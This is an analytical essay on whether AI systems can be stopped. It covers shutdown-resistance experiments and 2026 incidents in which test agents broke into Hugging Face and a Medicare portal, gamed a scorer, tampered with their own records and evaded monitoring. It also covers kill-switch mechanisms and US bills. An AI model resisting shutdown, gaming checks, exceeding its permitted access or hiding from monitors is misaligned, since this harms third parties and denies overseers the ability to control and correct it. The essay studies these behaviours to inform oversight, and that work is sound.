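Nobody has shown that the leading language models satisfy the conditions of these theorems, so researchers also test what the models do. In the best-known experiment, which Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown and went on answering problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

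These rates were for models with no instruction to accept shutdown. Adding one reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

A team at Google DeepMind then looked for the cause. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from July 2025, the team reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in only 7% of runs when it had no advance instruction about shutdown. This rose to 84% with an instruction to comply, and to 100% when the instruction also made clear that shutdown mattered more than the maths. Compliance stayed at 100% when the team told the model that it would be wiped and replaced. It was also 100% when the order to shut down came after the maths was finished. (The team counted any delay as a failure, including an attempt to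 hand in the answers first, so its figures are not directly comparable with Palisade's.)

The team concluded that the model was confused about which of two instructions to follow, and that the experiment gave little evidence of a survival drive. This conclusion seems right but limited. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, but the team did not test them on Grok 4, where Palisade's own instructions had worked least well. The team also warned that resistance could reappear in a modified version of the test.

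A commenter on the post argued instead that the models did work out that shutdown would stop them from finishing, as the coffee argument predicts, and that the explicit instruction merely outweighed this consideration. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance. For someone trying to stop an AI, this limit matters more than the dispute about motives, because the instruction has to be in place before the emergency.

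*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on more ordinary computer tasks in which a shortcut, usually a forbidden one, would help. The shortcuts included taking credits from another team's budget and tampering with controls that were about to shut a machine down. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for none. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference, but blocking the permitted route raised the number of cases from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Only some of the tasks involved shutdown, but a shutdown order also blocks the permitted route to finishing a job.

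The largest and most recent of these experiments, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), inserted stop requests into recordings of programming work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models could check a digital signature to verify that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The researchers also ran both sets of programming tasks without the signature check. In a separate test, they hid fake stop requests in files that the models read while working, and the correct response was to carry on.

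The results differ greatly between models. These are for the set of tasks with the most non-compliance:

| Model | Ignored a real request, signature check available | Ignored a real request, no signature check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
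| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the signature check, a model that readily obeys stop requests may also obey a forged one. That would be dangerous in a water plant, because anyone who could insert a sentence into a maintenance log might be able to halt the AI running the pumps. The check mostly solves this problem for Fable 5, but not for Qwen.

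Some models carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine. Their stated reasons were mostly mundane, such as that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 responded to one warning about its budget with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These don't look like attempts at self-preservation, but an agent that keeps working until its task is finished could still do damage if it is halfway through reconfiguring a substation.

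If a developer relied on 100,000 agents to cooperate with shutdown, a 1% failure rate would leave about 1,000 of them running. The developer can instead end the programs from outside, and the experiment did not test whether a model could prevent that. It also did not include GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that broke through the AI Security Institute's hardest network.

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge a more serious gap, which is that an AI would get a perfect score if it persuaded its operator never to ask for a shutdown. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Two other AI models read the transcripts and estimated the probability that each was a test. Their estimates averaged about 95% or higher for the standard programming tasks and 79% for the sessions with real developers, which is about the same as for transcripts of genuine use.

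*Can we just pull the plug?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this worry furthest. It argues that an AI smarter than humans would hide its plans until it had escaped and could no longer be shut down. The stop-request experiments showed no sign of this, since the models that resisted did so openly and often explained why. But an AI waiting for its chance would comply in every test, so perfect compliance could not rule out such a plan.

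## Whether anyone would notice in time

People can stop an AI only if they notice that something is wrong. Laboratory experiments cannot show how long that takes, because the researchers are watching from the start. Several incidents in 2026 provide better evidence. In each, AI agents got into computer systems their developers had not meant them to reach, and we know roughly when people found out.

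### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was putting several of its models through a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It intended the agents to work without access to the internet or each other.

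Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to earn a passing score, and on 8 July some began leaving messages for one another on an internal server meant only to supply them with software.

OpenAI later let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

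The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check their method. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's account puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised it was outside their task.

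The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face early on Saturday 11 July. That afternoon they ran their own commands on one of its machines, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, about two and a half days after the first data leaked.

Hugging Face's security tools raised signals during the attack. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the company did not connect them in time or give them a high enough priority. AI-assisted monitoring eventually linked the signals, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

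The cut-off may not have been the only reason the attack ended. Many of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, had already ended by the morning of 12 July, and the investigators could not determine why. The agents had also found little that would help them fool the scorer. An attacker with more reason to continue would have been a harder test of Hugging Face's defences.

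Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about agents interfering with the company's internal systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then realised that the attackers were its own agents, nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began.

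### The warnings that OpenAI already had

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own report gives the dates:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
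| 27 June | An alert about agents probing the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | Decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert after heavy agent activity had crashed the software server, and evidence that agents had taken it over | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' access, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

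Somebody at OpenAI had therefore seen part of the problem more than six weeks before the attack. Recognising what it meant was harder. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that it existed or why it mattered. A test of hacking skills is also supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking, which probably made the alerts easier to dismiss.

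The repair on 5 and 6 July dealt with the route that staff had found. Agents found another route and were back on the internet by 8 July, one day after the tests resumed.

OpenAI says its present monitoring, in which AI systems also examine the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for. Automated monitoring also misses some cases, and staff have to act on the alerts it does raise. They did not act on an alert on 27 June, and OpenAI has since tightened its rules on when staff must pause a run.

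### The Medicare portal and other cases

Another OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website on 18 June, about three weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the agent was researching public medical spending when the site blocked it, and that it got around the blocks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* adds that the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that it reached patient records.

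The government's systems did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI discovered it in mid-August, while reviewing older activity because of the Hugging Face case, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The notice was an email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian. Services Australia, the agency concerned, read the email on 11 September, notified the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

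The process therefore took 96 days. For about eight weeks nobody knew. OpenAI then knew for nearly four weeks before the government did, and the agency took another 12 days to ask its first question. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Better monitoring could have shortened only the initial eight-week delay.

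Nobody seems to have stopped this agent. It had presumably finished its task weeks before OpenAI found the record.

Jose and Thomas report that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents accessing external systems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest breach at least three months after it happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents, a count that also includes agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions.

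None of these cases meets Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control. Most began in tests, some of them with safeguards removed. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its ordinary products use, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons. In every incident, the developer could still halt the AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on models that OpenAI was running, so OpenAI could end their runs once it understood what they were doing.

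The delays may nevertheless make detection look better than it is, because they come only from incidents that somebody eventually discovered. OpenAI might never have found the Medicare case if the Hugging Face attack hadn't prompted it to search its old records. Nobody knows how many similar cases are still in other developers' records.

An AI inside a power company could also do its damage long before anyone finished investigating. The agents at Hugging Face spread from one machine to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, and that company has a capable security team. A utility with nobody on duty overnight would probably take longer to notice, unless the AI did something obvious such as switching off the power. Staff would then know something was wrong but not what had caused it.

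### Finding out who is responsible

When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it already knew that the attacker was an autonomous AI system that had carried out many thousands of actions from a large number of short-lived computing environments. It did not know which model was involved, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open-weight model without any. The attacker was in fact an experimental model that had escaped from its developer's own test, along with some agents running GPT-5.6 Sol.

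Attribution is hard partly because attackers rarely connect directly from their own machines. The agents worked through other people's accounts and public services, so the trail led first to organisations that had nothing to do with the attack. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from one of these intermediate machines while it was fighting the intrusion, according to the technical account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The company's investigation also found the name of an OpenAI server, but the connection was confirmed only on 20 July, when the two companies compared their findings.

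The amount of evidence was also a problem, with more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. Hugging Face first tried to analyse them with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to an open-weight model on its own hardware and completed the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

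After tracing an attack to a particular model, investigators still need to know whether a person ordered it. An agent following a criminal's instructions and an agent attacking on its own can leave the same traces on the victim's computers. In the Hugging Face case, the answer came from OpenAI's records, which contained the agents' instructions and reasoning. A government investigating an attack from abroad would need the developer, and perhaps another government, to hand over such records honestly. Because a state that had ordered an attack could claim that an AI had escaped, other governments might not believe a state whose AI really had.

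RAND researchers used an exercise called Robot Insurgency to explore how this uncertainty would affect a government's decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-hour exercise, which is designed for 10 to 16 people and which they ran four times in 2025 with different players. The 50 players across the four runs took the roles of senior US officials who had to agree on advice for the president. About a third had government experience, and the rest were analysts.

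At the start, the players learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players got confirmation that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread through systems worldwide and were taking over factories. Their motives were unknown, and they did not communicate.

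The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would need China's help very quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

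These responses conflict, because the United States could hardly mobilise its forces against China while asking China to help it secure the world's networks. If officials wrongly blamed China for a rogue AI's attack, they could start a conflict with the country whose cooperation they most needed, while the AI kept spreading. Waiting to be certain who was responsible would also give the AI more time. Players said fear of further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action.

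They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could begin these in the first hours, while investigators were still working.

The players also found that they had no fast way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model, trace its origin or owner, or judge whether an attack was deliberate or an accident. Many pointed out that most of the people able to do this were employed by AI companies. The players also did not know which machines were most at risk, or whether the government could shut down only those. Any such shutdown would need cooperation from the companies that make and operate the machines, including companies abroad. Many players also wanted secure communications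 and backup systems for infrastructure, and a response plan written in advance. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second half.

An exercise like this shows what informed people say they would do, which may differ from what officials would do in a real emergency. The designers also decided how far the AI had spread, so the pessimism about the second half partly reflects their choice. The first half seems more informative, because the players had to reason about an unknown attacker much as real officials would. The game made this easier in one respect, by giving players a reliable answer after a week. OpenAI needed nine days to recognise its own agents, and did so only because two companies happened to be investigating the same credentials.

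### Whether a capable AI would stay hidden

The agents in the 2026 incidents left traces that people eventually found. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a far more capable AI to avoid leaving such traces. Like the coffee-fetching robot, it would have a reason to avoid being switched off. If it understood its situation, it could also work out that people would switch it off or retrain it if they discovered that its goals conflicted with theirs. As long as people could still do so, obeying them would serve its goals better than resisting openly.

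The AI would therefore behave well while it prepared. It might place copies of itself on computers that nobody associated with it, or make itself so useful that people became reluctant to turn it off. It would act openly only once people could no longer stop it.

The value of a test depends heavily on whether the AI can recognise it. To take invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is hostile, that a hostile model would fail a test 80% of the time, and that a harmless model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is hostile falls to 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2%. But if a hostile model could recognise every test and always pass, the chance would stay at 10% however many tests people ran.

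The opposing view is that concealment is a skill, and that AI systems will try it before they are good at it. A model doesn't jump from being unable to deceive anyone to deceiving everyone. Somewhere in between, people should catch models that attempt it and fail. Waiting is also risky for the AI. Its developer may replace it within months, which could force it to act before it is ready, and one copy that acts too early could expose the rest. (The copies might all reason in the same way, however, in which case they could all wait.)

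The events of 2026 fit this second view fairly well. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents whose records they examined showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in places, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found no case in which an agent's stated aim was to deceive people. The agents also wrote out their plans in reasoning that OpenAI could read, and their activity was heavy enough to crash a server. Irregular's tests, described earlier, also fit this view, since GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at breaking into networks but hardly any better at avoiding detection.

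None of this refutes Yudkowsky and Soares, because their claim is about an AI capable enough to know when people would catch it. Even if clumsy systems gave many warnings, a later system could give none. In their book, they stress that methods that work on AI too weak to escape may fail on the first AI strong enough to do so, and that people might not get a second attempt.

Developers may also remove the warnings without removing the danger. Training a model to stop misbehaving should reduce the visible misbehaviour whether the model loses the tendency or learns to hide it. The model's written reasoning can help show which has happened, but only while the model has no incentive to disguise it. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues suggest may be one reason the agents made no effort to conceal theirs. If developers began to penalise suspicious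 reasoning, models might stop writing it down.

Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". It is too early to know whether it will be the last. Warnings from weaker systems seem likely to continue for a while, since today's models still leave many signs of what they are doing, but they help only if developers respond to them. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over one of its servers, and two days later the cyber tests were running again.

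## Shutting an AI down at its developer's data centres

If an AI runs only on machines that its developer owns or rents, the developer can in principle stop it within about a minute. But a shutdown takes several steps, and each can fail or harm people who depend on the AI.

### From the alert to the decision

A shutdown starts with an alert, and OpenAI and Anthropic now use AI systems to watch their agents and flag suspicious behaviour. OpenAI requires such monitoring for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from what succeeds. Since 7 August 2026, OpenAI has also required monitoring whenever GPT-6 Astra runs with tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

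Monitoring may fail to raise an alert. Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. According to Axios, the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and reliably caught only 8. METR and Redwood Research, the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, also reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

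After an alert, someone has to decide whether to stop the AI. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has required responders to a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, responders would presumably have paused the cybersecurity test after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the attack.

Half an hour is still a long time for an agent that works at computer speed. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*, OpenAI told members of Congress in a letter of 2 September that it wants its monitoring systems to shut down activity automatically when they detect a sufficiently serious problem.

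Whether that is wise depends on what a mistake would cost. To take invented figures, suppose that pausing an innocent research job wastes $10,000 of computing time, and that leaving a dangerous agent running does $10 million of damage. Pausing is then worthwhile if there is more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the alert is genuine. Now suppose the AI also serves hospitals and banks, and a mistaken shutdown would itself do $10 million of damage. The chance would have to be above one half. A developer can therefore let software stop a research job on slight evidence, but for a product that many people rely on it needs either better evidence or a milder first response. (If the agent could do $10 billion of damage, the threshold for the product would also fall to about 1 in 1,000.)

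### Cutting the AI off

The mildest response is to revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems. The software company MuleSoft sells a tool that does this and can halt a single request, one agent or a customer's whole account. Few organisations seem ready to stop their own agents. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks. In the survey, 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

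Revoking credentials fails if the agent has others or finds another way in, as OpenAI learned in July. Revoking them over a false alarm does limited harm, though it could lock out an agent halfway through a payment or a repair.

The next step is to stop the model from producing anything more for the agent. On 9 November, OpenAI announced a system for this called Control Room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* explains how it works. Every research job gets an identification number. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room blocks the request. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the software stores recent permissions for a short time to cope with the number of requests.

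*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the check in the software that handles requests to its models because that software is uniform and has only a few parts, while researchers' own code varies and changes often. If Control Room breaks down, every request is refused. In November this protection covered research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A fault in Control Room could therefore halt a great deal of harmless research, which is probably acceptable. Customers' products rely on separate shutdown tools.

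After Control Room cuts off the model, the rest of the research job may keep running, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. An ordinary program that the agent had already installed on someone else's computer could also keep running. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent tests, and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many interventions were false alarms. The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. If responders first use their full half hour, the 35 seconds make up only about 2% of the total time.

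If the agent may have taken over the servers, staff have to halt them, and may not know where every copy is. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay about the turmoil at OpenAI in November 2023, imagined trying to shut down GPT-4, then the company's leading model. Staff would have had to stop several versions on possibly dozens of separate systems. They would also have needed help from Microsoft, which ran its own copies, and might have missed an experimental copy that nobody had catalogued. A developer can also restart an AI by mistake, as Microsoft did with its offensive chatbot Tay in 2016. It took Tay offline after 16 hours, then accidentally put it back online a week later during testing. OpenAI says it now checks continually for models running outside Control Room.

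The last steps are to cut the data centre's network links or its power. An agent without a network can keep calculating but can't reach anything outside the data centre. Cutting the power stops it completely, provided that staff also switch off the backup batteries and generators. Both measures would disrupt service for every other customer using the building, and a power cut could erase evidence that investigators need. Axios also describes a proposal for chips that would not work without a valid licence.

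Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, thinks a kill switch is "not enough" and wants the industry to concentrate on continuous, automated monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has endorsed switches that humans control. The July attack mostly supports Gates, since OpenAI could have ended the agents' runs at any time but did not know it needed to. But monitoring would have been little use without a reliable switch, and Control Room combines the two.

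### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Developers stopped parts of their own work several times in 2026, which is the best evidence that they can.

| Developer | What stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | All access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Later in June |
| OpenAI, 20 July | The service that ran isolated workspaces for training | Returned with restrictions |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
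| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber tests and riskier training environments | Training after several weeks; cyber tests unclear |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 1 October |

The June case is the only one in which a developer withdrew products from all their users, and it began with a government order. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department placed export controls on the two models after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

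OpenAI's summer pauses were narrower. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued while the largest planned runs were on hold. OpenAI's September post, *Path to Astra*, says the company restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said in August it did not need to slow down, but Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described the pauses in the table.

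A developer that stops one model can use its chips for others. On 7 August, OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments because of its possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while that allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The main harm to OpenAI was therefore probably a delay to its best model, which matters a good deal when competitors are still training theirs.

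OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and blocked internet access before it resumed training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could still reach it undetected with more effort.

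These pauses show that a developer can stop its own AI when it wants to and the AI does not resist. Stopping an AI that was interfering with the shutdown would be much harder, and so would withdrawing a product that provided most of the developer's income.

### Why people might hesitate

In early July, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents but mistook their behaviour for an ordinary security fault. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. People will usually be unsure at first whether an AI is dangerous, because the early signs look much like the faults that engineers deal with every week.

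People who are unsure whether to shut an AI down tend to wait, because a shutdown is certain to do harm while the AI may not be dangerous. The essay from Second Thoughts adds that if the shutdown works, nothing happens, so nobody can prove that it was necessary. NASA's managers faced this problem in 1986, when they were warned that cold weather made it dangerous to launch the space shuttle Challenger. They launched it and all the crew died, but if they had delayed, there would have been no explosion to prove them right.

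Each decision to wait for better information can seem reasonable. In 2022, NASA left a rocket on its launch pad as a storm approached because moving it indoors would have delayed the programme. Managers kept hoping for a better forecast, and by the time a hurricane was clearly coming, it was too late to move the rocket.

Having the authority to stop something may not be enough either. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but was pressured into taking him back. Senior employees had been about to receive multimillion-dollar payouts from a share sale that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion. A reader of the essay objected that the board lost because it never gave a good reason, and that people would accept the shutdown of an AI if they heard one. That seems partly right, but a developer acting early enough to prevent serious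 harm may have only weak evidence to offer.

Second Thoughts recommends settling the criteria for a shutdown in advance, rehearsing the shutdown, and giving the decision to somebody independent, like the safety officer who can destroy a rocket that veers off course. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does some of this. A responder who pauses a run on uncertain evidence is following the rule and does not have to persuade a manager that the danger is real. However, it is a company rule, which OpenAI can change.

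### The AI Kill Switch Act

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Two members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill on 23 July to change this. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, priced at American cloud rates. It applies only if the company also offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt.

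Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would have to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) within 15 days of learning of it. Incidents include an AI sabotaging a lawful order to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage also counts.

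If DHS determined that an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed, and DHS would check. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but would have to comply in the meantime. It could also go to court.

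The bill also directs DHS to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model down or returning a service to an earlier version, and whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

A company that broke the rules would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company with the minimum qualifying revenue of $500 million a year would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it might lose less by paying the penalty than by obeying an order that stopped all its sales. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably worry such a company more than the penalty.

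The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the Hugging Face attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Even a released model might not be covered at first, because a new product has no revenue from the previous year. The revenue requirement is ambiguous, though, and could refer to all of a company's large models together. DHS could also close this gap when it updates the definitions of covered companies and technology, which the bill requires it to do every year.

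It would not have that power over the definition of an incident, which excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exclusion is sensible because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and a company that had to report every case might test less. But the July attack began inside a test, and lawyers could argue over whether it was still part of the test once the agents had broken into another company. Ending the exclusion as soon as an AI got out of its test environment would avoid this problem.

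Timing is another weakness. An attack like the one on Hugging Face can spread within hours, so fifteen days may be too long, although it would have been faster than OpenAI's notice to Australia's government about the Medicare portal. DHS would also have to wait for an incident, though not necessarily for serious damage, because an attempt to hide from monitoring would be enough.

### Who should hold the switch

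Under Lieu's bill, the company could use its kill switch whenever it liked, and the government could order it to. The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Republican Senator John Kennedy, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but leave control of it to the companies, not the government. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended rule would reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into a program that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican congressman, introduced a House bill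 with the same name eight days later.

The company knows its systems best and can act fastest, but it loses the most money from a shutdown. A government has less reason to protect the company's sales, but it may understand the system poorly, and it could use the power against a company it disliked. Lieu's bill guards against such abuse by requiring a report to Congress on every order and by allowing an appeal in court. But it defines loss of control so broadly that an agent pursuing almost any unintended goal could give DHS grounds to act. An order like the one in June could also affect far more people than officials intended. Still, a law that leaves the decision entirely to the company does not help if the company hesitates, which seems a more likely failure than having no way to shut the system down.

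The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the government act earlier. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That could stop a dangerous model before its release, but the Secretary would have to judge a risk rather than establish that something had happened. There is also a dispute over how far the bill should override state laws. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the government's standards institute develop ways to track and control agents, but WLRN's account mentions no power to order a shutdown.

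None of these bills had become law by late November. Lieu's was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and he wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control the House and he will be their fourth-ranking member.

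## Stopping copies that run outside the developer's control

A developer can directly shut down only the copies it runs. OpenAI could halt the agents that attacked Hugging Face because the models behind them were still on its own machines. If the weights had also been copied to outside servers, OpenAI would have needed help from whoever ran those servers.

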